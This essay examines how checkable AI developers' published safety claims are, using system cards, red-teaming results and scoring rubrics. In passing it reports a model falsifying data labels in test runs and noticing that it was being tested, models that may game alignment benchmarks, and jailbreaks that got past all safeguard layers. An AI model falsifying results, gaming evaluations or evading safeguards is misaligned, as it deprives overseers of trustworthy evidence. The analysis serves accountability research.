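# Specificity and falsifiability of safety claims in AI developer publications

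## Safety claims and what makes one checkable

Companies that build large AI models also publish documents about how safe those models are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release reports on the tests they ran on their major models, and they keep written policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. These documents contain many safety claims, which are published statements that a model, a safeguard or a developer's process is safe, adequate or below some level of concern. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on such claims because few of them can test a model themselves. Some claims are precise enough that a person with the right access could show them to be wrong, while others contain nothing that can be checked.

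Two OpenAI publications discuss attempts to get past the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, in different levels of detail. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, says that OpenAI had continued its "program of rigorous testing, internal and external red-teaming, and remediation." The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, includes a result from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio sent biology requests to a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%.

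The SecureBio result is easier to dispute than the word "rigorous" because it gives specific figures. A reader could argue that 82.9% is too low, or that turning away almost 5% of innocent requests is too much.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines red-teaming as testing a system by "methodically probing it as an adversary would." For a chatbot, this often means that people or other AI models write prompts to try to provoke a harmful answer. A prompt that gets around the model's refusals is called a jailbreak. But people use "red-teaming" for quite different activities. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outside firms described their job as simulating hackers to find security flaws, while another practitioner compared it to content moderation. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry cases and research papers, found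 that the exercises differ in their purpose, what is attacked, who the testers are, what resources they have, and what decisions follow. So "we red-teamed the model" could mean an afternoon with a few contractors or something like OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

### Where the claims appear

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at given danger levels. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of twelve leading companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

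Frameworks tie thresholds to consequences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold, the first of its models to do so. The framework therefore required safeguards even for the company's internal use of Astra.

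A system card (some developers call it a model card or model report) is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The Astra card covers jailbreaks, health advice, deception, monitoring and several dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was still revising it almost four weeks after the launch.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the remaining risk from its models is. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish these rather than safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Its concern is that publishing only safety cases would distort what people believe about the risk. Anthropic has committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publishing risk reports, and an Anthropic system card from July 2026 includes a section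 for updates to them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short launch post for people who will not read the card, makes seven points about Astra. In four of them, it claims that Astra is safer in some respect than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a fifth it admits that Astra is harder to monitor. Comparisons like these can be true even if both models are unsafe.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, reviewed several launch posts in July 2024. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* concludes that their specific claims about test scores are almost always correct, but the headlines above them often mislead. In one of its examples, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a standard multiple-choice exam, using a prompting technique that it had not applied to the rival models in the same chart. With the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the technique in a caption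 but did not say that the rivals had been tested without it.

### Five kinds of statement

The statements in these documents come in roughly five kinds. The simplest is a test result, such as Astra refusing 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests. A threshold claim places a model above or below a danger level. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it did not reach the next level, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty."

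A sufficiency claim is a statement that safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership made one when it determined that Astra's protections were sufficient for a public launch. A process claim is a statement that the developer did some safety work, not a statement of what the work found. The "rigorous testing" sentence is purely a process claim. The last type is a promise, such as OpenAI's statement in the Astra card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that the model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

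Vishwarupe and colleagues instead sort claims by the work that produced them. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper and the evidence needed to evaluate it. Their five types are below. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives to someone attempting harm.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence a checker needs | What developers tend to leave out |
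|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public test | Prompts, rules for judging answers, exact model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% against the base model | Training settings, reward model, test pipeline, base model | Reward model and pipeline |
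| Red-team summary | An outside team found no weapons uplift above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, rubric, model version | Jailbreaks and rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

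The examples are illustrative, and the last column is an interpretation of common practice rather than a count. Still, the table is useful as a checklist. For example, the SecureBio result can be treated as a harmlessness evaluation. OpenAI names the test (BioTIER), the tester and the safeguarded setup, and explains that an answer counts as a refusal if a panel of AI judges finds that it doesn't really address the request. The card omits the prompts, so nobody else can rerun the test from it. Pure process claims and promises don't fit anywhere in the table, since no prompt set or rubric would settle them.

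### From a score to "safe enough"

Vishwarupe and colleagues also separate descriptive claims, such as that a model scored X on a test, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough or that its risks are adequately mitigated. They count a claim as normative if the paper uses it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a release, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. The same test score can therefore be background in one paper and a safety claim in another.

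*Path to Astra* makes both descriptive and normative claims. The 91.5% refusal rate is descriptive, while OpenAI's stated belief that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" is normative. A 91.5% refusal rate could be plenty or far too low to support that belief, depending on facts that the percentage does not contain. For example, if an attacker tried ten jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This calculation is crude because attempts are not really independent, OpenAI picked the prompts to be hard, and the public version of Astra has further layers of protection that this test may not reflect.

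Sometimes the testers themselves decline to treat a low rate of misbehavior as evidence of alignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a large improvement, but Apollo had only three days, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. OpenAI reports in the card that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehavior do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

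Critics have complained about this gap for a while. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* dates from when OpenAI was describing its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its main criticism is that companies report results, often strong ones, without explaining why those results indicate safety. OpenAI has since supplied part of the explanation. The Astra card gives a cutoff of 0.600 and a score of 0.528 on a test of predicting which engineered viral shells will assemble properly. The company calls the cutoff preliminary, and it may be in the wrong place, but readers have a specific number to dispute.

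Vishwarupe and colleagues think safety claims become harder to check as the stakes rise. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition benchmark with public code and data, but they rate the reproducibility of a system card's overall conclusion about large-scale risk as "near zero." They call this an evidential inversion. Because of it, they propose tiers of disclosure for evidence too sensitive to publish.

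### Specific, falsifiable, verifiable, true, effective

"Checkable" covers at least five properties, and a safety claim can have some without the others.

- Specificity is how far a claim names its method, quantity, conditions and outcome.
- Falsifiability is whether some stated or obvious observation would show the claim to be wrong.
- Verifiability is whether someone outside the company can get the evidence needed to check it.
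- Truth is whether the claim is correct.
- Effect is whether the work behind the claim changed a decision or reduced a risk.

The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is informative to the extent that it rules things out. A forecast of "rain or no rain tomorrow" can't fail, so it is uninformative. Popper used the idea to distinguish science from non-science, but grading safety claims doesn't require deciding whether he was right to do so.

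Specific claims can be false. On September 3, OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. It replaced them on September 22 because it had set up the tests incorrectly. If anything, this is a point in favor of the numbers, because the company would have had nothing to correct if it had written only that Astra "performs strongly on health questions."

Specific claims can also be impossible for an outsider to verify. OpenAI reports that Astra, working without human guidance, broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI withholds the browser's name and how the attack works because the flaws may remain unpatched. The secrecy seems justified, but readers still have to take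 the claim on trust.

A claim can be falsifiable without being very specific. OpenAI says that previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits when it tried them on Astra in a benchmark of software attacks. A single qualifying exploit would refute this, even though OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it tried. OpenAI also says that some broadly reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort." This is very likely true, but almost no discovery would refute it. If someone found such a jailbreak within a week, OpenAI could reply that a week is considerable.

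A promise is kept or broken rather than true or false, and the developer may have meant it sincerely either way. For a promise, the equivalent of falsifiability is that a reader could recognize a breach. On September 1, OpenAI promised to share more about its cyber safeguard testing in the Astra system card. The card came out two days later with several pages on the subject, so OpenAI kept that promise. Its promise about monitoring is harder to check because OpenAI doesn't say what the "limit" is. Monitoring could get much worse, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had crossed that limit.

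### Why grade the wording at all

The wording of safety claims is worth grading because outsiders have little other evidence of whether a model is safe. They usually can't rerun the tests or read the internal reports. For example, OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of a longer internal document, which informed the decision to launch. If the public wording is vague, outsiders have no other source to clarify it.

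Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety that can be cleanly verified or falsified." The essay is about loss of control, the risk that AI systems undermine or escape human oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, finds company claims about this risk too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and adds that no company's public claims cover all of the important questions. Precise scores don't fully solve this, because when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it better behaved or just taught it to game the benchmark.

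Cotra concludes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" these claims is premature. The field first needs much more concrete evidence, in enough detail that outside scientists can form their own views. Competitors could then copy methods that work, people without a financial stake in going faster could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators did a decent job.

This complaint somewhat weakens the case for grading, because scoring a sentence's precision produces no new evidence about risk. Scoring can still locate the sentences where evidence is missing, which seems like a reasonable first step toward asking for it. The complaint also fits some topics better than others. OpenAI gives numeric cutoffs for several of its biology tests but none for how much monitoring it is willing to lose.

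### Work that changes nothing

Effect is the hardest of the five properties to judge from a publication's text. A hollow process is safety activity that people carry out or report but that does not affect decisions or reduce risk. Workplace safety researchers have a similar concept called "safety clutter." Drew Rae and colleagues coined the term in 2018 for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but "do not contribute to the safety of operational work." Lingard repeats this definition in *What is safety clutter, really?* AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes a crew that heard identical hazard information at three meetings on the same day, for the same task.

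Precise wording doesn't rule out a hollow process. A manager could write up those three meetings with times, topics and attendance, and every statement would be specific, verifiable and true. Whether vague wording is a sign of a hollow process is a separate, empirical question.

Occasionally a document shows that testing led to a change in a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a successor to Astra. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the outer layer of safety filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The model was released publicly on November 17. Versions with all production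 safeguards had refused the task all along, so the fix strengthened a backup layer rather than closing a hole that ordinary users could have reached.

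## Splitting a document into claims and scoring each one

To calculate what share of a company's safety claims are specific, a researcher must first decide where one claim ends and the next begins. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), the content analysis theorist Klaus Krippendorff held that this choice shapes a study more than any other and is the least visible in its results.

The share of a document's claims that are quantified depends on how its sentences are split, and more than one split can be defensible. In the introduction to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports in one sentence that it ran its full suite of safety evaluations, applied its Preparedness Framework, did targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and for biology, and collected feedback from "nearly 200 early-access partners." If the sentence counts as one claim, 100% of its claims are quantified, because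 it contains a number. If it counts as five claims, the figure falls to 20%, because only the claim about partners has a number.

People who check facts in AI-written text have run into the same problem. The metric FActScore breaks a text into small claims and reports how many of them a trusted source supports. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found that the score depends on how the text is split.

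OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports factual errors both by claim and by response. Compared with its predecessor, o3, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking had a 65% smaller share of claims with an error and a 78% smaller share of responses with at least one major error. For gpt-5-main, the faster model, the reductions against GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. The improvement looks larger when measured by response, though the unit isn't the only difference, since the count by claim also includes minor errors.

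### How small a claim should be

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties of a minimal, or "atomic," claim: it can't be split further without losing meaning, it keeps enough information to match the original, it can be understood without the surrounding text, and it can be verified. Requiring the last property makes sense for fact-checking but would undermine a study of vagueness. Graders would discard sentences like "we tested rigorously" before scoring them, so a document full of such sentences would look precise.

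Atomic claims are also too small for this purpose. OpenAI's instructions to o3 for listing the facts in a chatbot's answer split two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, and include a warning that one answer could contain up to 100. Splitting a fairly precise sentence such as "nineteen biologists spent 380 hours attacking the model" this way would produce separate claims about the number of people, their profession and the hours, each missing most of what a specific claim needs.

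A more workable unit is one finding, activity or promise with all the details that qualify it. The grader splits a sentence when one part could be false while another is true and each part needs its own evidence. Under this rule, the GPT-5.5 sentence contains five claims and the sentence about biologists contains one.

The grader also needs a rule for which statements count as safety claims, and published definitions differ. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, count statements about what a system can or can't do, or about a threat that the developer mitigated. Read literally, this definition excludes a sentence about how many hours the testers worked. Vishwarupe and colleagues count published assertions about safety that are likely to inform governance, standards or purchasing decisions, so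 they would include that sentence if it were part of a red-teaming summary. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, also includes implied claims, such as when a table suggests that a risk is under control. This broader definition covers more, but two graders could easily disagree about what a table implies.

### Compound sentences, summaries, hedges and references

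When Zhu traces commitments in safety frameworks, a list that follows "including" is treated as part of the commitment, and a list that follows "for example" as only an illustration. The same rule works for splitting a document into claims. The GPT-5.5 sentence introduces its red-teaming with "including," so the cybersecurity and biology exercises each count as a claim.

Summaries can cause the same claim to be counted twice. OpenAI writes at the start of the GPT-5 card that it has made "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" and gives the error rates later. Scoring the two passages separately would penalize the card for the vaguer wording of its introduction, so it seems fairer to merge them and score the more detailed version. But a summary that goes beyond the details below it should count as a separate claim. For example, after several cybersecurity tests, OpenAI concludes that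 the GPT-5 series "does not meet the threshold for high cyber risk." None of the individual results amounts to that conclusion.

Each claim should keep its hedges. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 and found that attacks tailored to the model over several messages "may occasionally succeed." If a grader dropped the hedge, the claim would be stronger than the one OpenAI published. Some hedged claims are still fairly specific. METR concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers by more than a factor of ten. "Unlikely" is loose, but readers know what size of effect METR meant. They can't tell from "occasionally" whether Microsoft meant one attack in ten or one in ten thousand.

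Claims that rely on other documents are harder to score. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's automated monitors without testing them again. The GPT-5 system card reprints the old results but refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for more about the testing and a full description of the threats OpenAI considered. One solution is to score the claim twice, once from the card alone and once with the documents it names. The difference between the scores measures how much the reader has to look up.

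Sometimes the missing detail isn't in any public document. Samadi gives little or no credit for work that a company doesn't report, because graders can't assess it. Samadi can give partial credit for a redaction if the company explains what it withheld and why.

Graders should also save a dated copy of the document. OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, more than eight months after publication, so two people who graded the card a year apart could have read different sets of claims.

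### Seventy-four claims in the GPT-5 card

Khuu and colleagues split the whole GPT-5 card, about 60 pages, into claims. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, each looked for claims. They then met with a third expert, who specializes in safety-critical systems, to agree on a list. The meetings took about ten hours over three weeks and produced a list of 74 claims, which is about eight minutes of discussion per claim. The researchers linked every claim to its original text and published the material, so others can dispute their choices. They didn't report how often the two annotators had agreed before the meetings.

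Next, the researchers asked what each claim was supposed to show. Engineers normally write down requirements before they build a system and then collect evidence that the system meets them. OpenAI's card lists no requirements, so the researchers inferred 22 from its claims. One is that GPT-5 shall hallucinate at a lower rate than previous models. This is easy to test if everyone agrees on how to count hallucinations.

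Another requirement is that GPT-5 "shall include ongoing research and evaluation" of conversations that may indicate emotional dependency or distress. It comes from a passage in which OpenAI says it is studying such conversations and expects to share more soon. Khuu and colleagues use this requirement as their main example of vagueness because it describes an intention to do research rather than any measurable behavior of the system. Almost any amount of research would satisfy it, even if the model made users more dependent.

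The claims were also spread unevenly across the requirements. Twenty-nine of the 74, or about 39%, supported the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability. Only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. OpenAI reports scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence of fairness, but it doesn't define fairness.

Because many claims can rest on the same evidence, the count of 29 shows where OpenAI put its effort in writing the card but not how strong the case for biological safety is. When the researchers drew a diagram of the argument, half of the evidence for this requirement concerned whether the safeguards worked. The diagram also separated chemical from biological risks, which OpenAI discusses under one heading. The chemical argument rested on one threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while the biological argument had three further lines of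 support. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A grader who treated "biological and chemical" as one claim would miss how little of the testing covered chemical risks.

A weakness of working backward like this is that the inferred requirement is partly the researchers' own reading. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology as a precaution and argued that its safeguards were good enough, but never promised that GPT-5 would have little biological capability. Someone who wrote the requirement differently would match different claims to it. Scoring the claims directly avoids this extra interpretation, but doesn't show which topics have hardly any support.

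### Four fields, each scored from 0 to 2

The illustrative sheet below borrows from several published rubrics. Its anchors (written descriptions of what earns each score) and its attention to how a test was set up come from Samadi. It also draws on a 2024 rubric for safety frameworks that calls for precise language and clear pass/fail criteria for tests. It has three levels, like STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

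| Field | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A label only, such as "tested" or "red-teamed" | Either what the testers tried to do or how they judged the results | Both |
| Quantity | No number | A number that lacks a base or pools different tests | Numbers for one test, with the base needed to interpret them, such as hours or attempts |
| Conditions | None | Some of the model version, safeguards, tools, access and time allowed | All the conditions that could plausibly change the result |
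| Outcome | No finding beyond the fact that the work took place | A finding in general words, such as "robust" or "safer" | A definite finding that a repeat of the test could contradict |

The grader writes down the four scores in order, with the passage that justifies each. A claim scored 1-2-0-0 has a partly explained method and good numbers, but no stated conditions or results.

The next table shows five wordings of one claim, that OpenAI red-teamed GPT-5. The first four paraphrase statements in the GPT-5 card. The fifth adds invented details to show what a claim would need for full marks. The API is the interface that outside software developers use to access the model.

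| Wording | Method | Quantity | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. We carried out extensive red-teaming. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Over 400 external testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours red-teaming. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Nineteen testers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours trying to get useful bioweapons help from the model. | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D. As in C, and they worked through the API over ten days. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, 3 of which gave specific, actionable information that we think is useful for developing bioweapons. | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
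| E. As in D, and they attacked the release version with its refusals on and its output monitor off. Two outside biologists judged every report against a published rubric. When we turned the monitor on, it blocked all three useful answers. | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wording B describes only the effort put into testing, though it sounds much more impressive than A. That is still real information, because a company that tested for an afternoon couldn't honestly write it. The hours average about twelve and a half per person, spread over topics as different as violent attacks, bioweapons and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI could have published the same sentence even if the testers had found ten times as many jailbreaks.

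Elsewhere, the card reports different results from two outside testers, neither of which a reader could infer from the 5,000 hours. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, found no jailbreak in 80 hours that got past every layer of protection and still produced a high-quality answer. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public information about the safeguards, found a jailbreak that evaded all the layers, and OpenAI was patching it.

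C is more precise than B about who did what, but its outcome score is still 0. D is the first to report what happened. A reader can calculate from it that the testers needed about 8 hours for each reported jailbreak and about 127 hours for each one that OpenAI considered useful for bioweapons. Someone could repeat the exercise and find that the true figure is far lower.

D loses a point on method because OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided which reports were useful. It loses another on conditions because the monitor's role is unclear. OpenAI says a prototype of its monitoring system was on during all the bioweapons campaigns, and also that its monitor would have blocked the three useful answers. A reader can't tell from this whether the prototype missed those answers or recorded them without blocking.

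E fixes both problems. It would also get full marks if the monitor had missed all three answers, since the sheet gives points for stating a result clearly, whether the result is good or bad.

### Yes or no, three levels, or letter grades

The simplest scale uses yes-or-no questions, as researchers did when they scored companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. These questions are quick to answer and leave little room for argument if they are narrow enough. Asking whether the claim reports what the testers found separates wordings A to C from D and E, but asking whether it contains a number puts B in the same group as E, which is a serious mistake. A yes-or-no scale also cannot record partial answers, such as D's description of its conditions.

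*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading whole frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, rather than scoring individual claims, and offers 21 indicators to guide the grading. The criteria include whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can scrutinize it. Each grade combines three judgments: how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes. The rubric covers the wording of commitments mainly under transparency.

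Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed the rubric when only four companies had published frameworks, and they did not grade any companies with it. They expected that graders would struggle to distinguish the middle grades. They suggested having experts do the grading through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Expert grading suits questions like whether a framework is credible, where expertise matters and a checklist would not settle the question.

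Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later scored twelve companies in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria. They object that broad criteria like "clarity" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They give supporting quotes and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the exact passage.

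Three levels seem like a reasonable compromise for scoring the wording of single claims. With four fields, three levels need twelve anchors (written descriptions of each level) and six levels need twenty-four, and graders would have to be able to tell each anchor from its neighbors. It is much harder to explain how a B-grade description of a method differs from a C-grade one than how a bare label differs from a partial description. A finer scale would mostly add disagreement between graders, unless somebody could define the extra levels.

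### What a score can't capture

Scoring covers only the claims a document makes, so a company's score doesn't fall if it never mentions a risk. Scoring also doesn't capture how a text portrays the company and everyone else. Discourse analysis is better suited to both problems because it examines how language makes certain ideas seem natural or legitimate, including through what a text leaves out.

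*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) applied this method to 75 documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers found the documents by searching each company's website for seven words, such as "harm," "trust" and "accountability." Most were blog-style updates (38) or opinion pieces (28). Two of the researchers developed the codes together on small random samples, and one then coded the full set. The codes covered content, such as "Developer Responsibility," and style, such as "Metaphors."

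De and colleagues found that companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely say who would answer for actual harm. Companies also compare their work to that of heavily regulated industries. Anthropic, for instance, likens the evaluation of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and flight tests for new aircraft. This comparison might not count as a claim, and if it did, it would score 0-0-0-0 on the four-field sheet. The score would not capture De and colleagues' point that such comparisons help present the companies as the right people to manage a dangerous technology.

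On the other hand, their study can't show how many of the companies' claims are checkable, or whether Google is more specific than OpenAI. They describe their readings as interpretive and not generalizable. The sample also limits what they can conclude about accountability, because companies are unlikely to spell out in opinion pieces who pays when something goes wrong. The companies' contracts or system cards might be clearer. A scoring study could report, for example, that 30% of a system card's claims have a definite outcome, but it wouldn't show that every one of those claims was about a risk the company had chosen.

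The two methods can complement each other. A discourse analyst who suspects that companies are vague about accountability could list and score every statement on the subject. A grader who finds a cluster of low scores could read those passages closely to see how the vague wording serves the company.

### Common errors

A long document can look more specific than it is. OpenAI's cards have ranged from 1 page for GPT-3 to about 60 for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a longer card will usually contain more specific claims because it contains more claims overall. Reporting the share of claims at each score is better than reporting the total, although a company could still raise its share of high-scoring claims by adding many precise claims about minor matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardizing how companies report their tests, warns of a related risk, that developers might present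 a high completeness score as proof of good evaluation when the score measures only how well they documented it.

Graders also tend to give credit for any number. The GPT-5.5 card mentions feedback from "nearly 200 early-access partners", but the sentence doesn't include what they said. A percentage can be even more misleading. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that its system-level protections cover 100% of gpt-5-thinking's traffic. That figure belongs under conditions, because it means that the automated checks apply to every conversation, not that they catch everything. The figure that belongs under outcome is the second-stage monitor's catch rate, which was about 84% on a set of deliberately difficult examples. About 35% of what it flagged there was harmless.

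Averaging the four fields is the most damaging error. A claim that fully describes its method, numbers and conditions but omits the outcome scores 2-2-2-0, for a total of 6 out of 8. Wording D, with 1-2-1-2, also totals 6, even though D includes the finding that testers got useful bioweapons information from the model. Weighting the fields reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Samadi's rubric has eight weighted categories that add up to 100, and the heaviest, safeguards and remaining risk, is worth 18. A document with no information on that subject could still score 82.

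Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung advised against a single overall grade because of this danger. For readers who want one anyway, they suggest weighting the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance and then multiplying them. Multiplication stops a strong score from hiding a zero, since the product is then zero. But the weights can't make one category matter more than another. In (w₁ × E) × (w₂ × A) × (w₃ × S), they combine into one constant, w₁w₂w₃, which scales every framework's grade equally. To weight the categories differently, w₁, w₂ and w₃ would have to be exponents.

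Multiplying the four scores would also undervalue many useful claims. "The model refused 91 of 100 test prompts" would score zero if the company left out the conditions, the same as "we carried out extensive red-teaming." It's simpler to publish all four scores and list the claims with no outcome separately, whatever their totals.

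## Asking what result would prove the claim wrong

A developer can report a test's numbers, conditions and findings in full and still draw a conclusion from it that no score could overturn. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it published results from four biology tests. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation," meaning scores were getting too close to the top to separate strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of its "High" danger level.

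Rerunning the test could show that any of the four scores is wrong. The conclusion is much harder to refute, because OpenAI didn't say which scores would have changed it. If o3 had beaten the experts by another ten points, OpenAI could have published the same sentence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows companies' safety work on the websites AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims Analysis, made this complaint in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

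The o3 report lacked a falsification condition, which is a result, named by the developer, that would overturn its conclusion. A grader can look for one by starting from the conclusion and working backward:

1. Find the conclusion. It is usually a sentence that places the model below a danger level or calls its safeguards sufficient, and it may be many pages away from the scores.
2. Find the tests that the developer says support it. A report can list a dozen tests when only two of them mattered to the decision.
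3. Look for a threshold, meaning a score on those tests that would have led to a different conclusion.
4. Check whether the developer set the threshold before it saw the scores.
5. Ask whether a dangerous model would have scored high on the test. If it wouldn't have, a low score means very little.

A threshold needs to be set before testing, because a developer that already has the scores can choose one to fit them. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a way to document language models in high-stakes uses. The researchers tested a system that writes reports, and it averaged 0.92 on their scale. Their framework calls for setting a minimum score on each dimension in advance, but they admit that they hadn't done so. They note that a minimum of 0.80 would have failed the system on two dimensions. A company eager to release the system could have picked a lower minimum after seeing the scores, and readers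 would have had no way of knowing.

### When a low score means something

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, including by giving it useful tools, letting it reason at length, and allowing it several attempts. In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, Meta reported low scores on some tests of hacking ability and inferred that its model wasn't dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.

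Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on some of the AI research tasks in RE-Bench and that the previous version scored 0.21. METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 with that previous version. Anthropic wrote that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there might be a good reason for it.

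Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at some worrying rate *p* or at half that rate, and testers send it *n* prompts without seeing any harm. The odds that the worrying rate is the true one then shrink by a factor of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a model's rate of harmful responses is equally likely to be a worrying rate or half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a test with no harmful responses cuts the reader's probability for it from 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result cuts it only to about 44%. A clean test can therefore be strong evidence about common harms and almost no evidence about rare ones, which include most of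 the catastrophic ones. Cutting the odds of the worrying rate tenfold takes 458 prompts in the first case and roughly 4,600 in the second, all without a harmful response. These figures assume that the prompts are more or less independent, which may not be true of prompts written by a single team.

Kaur also applies the formula to skilled attackers. If a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But if the team would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence either way. A test's value as evidence depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. Meta's test had the same problem, but with low scores, since a model that could solve everything and a model that could solve almost nothing would both have scored around 5%.

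### How STREAM grades thresholds

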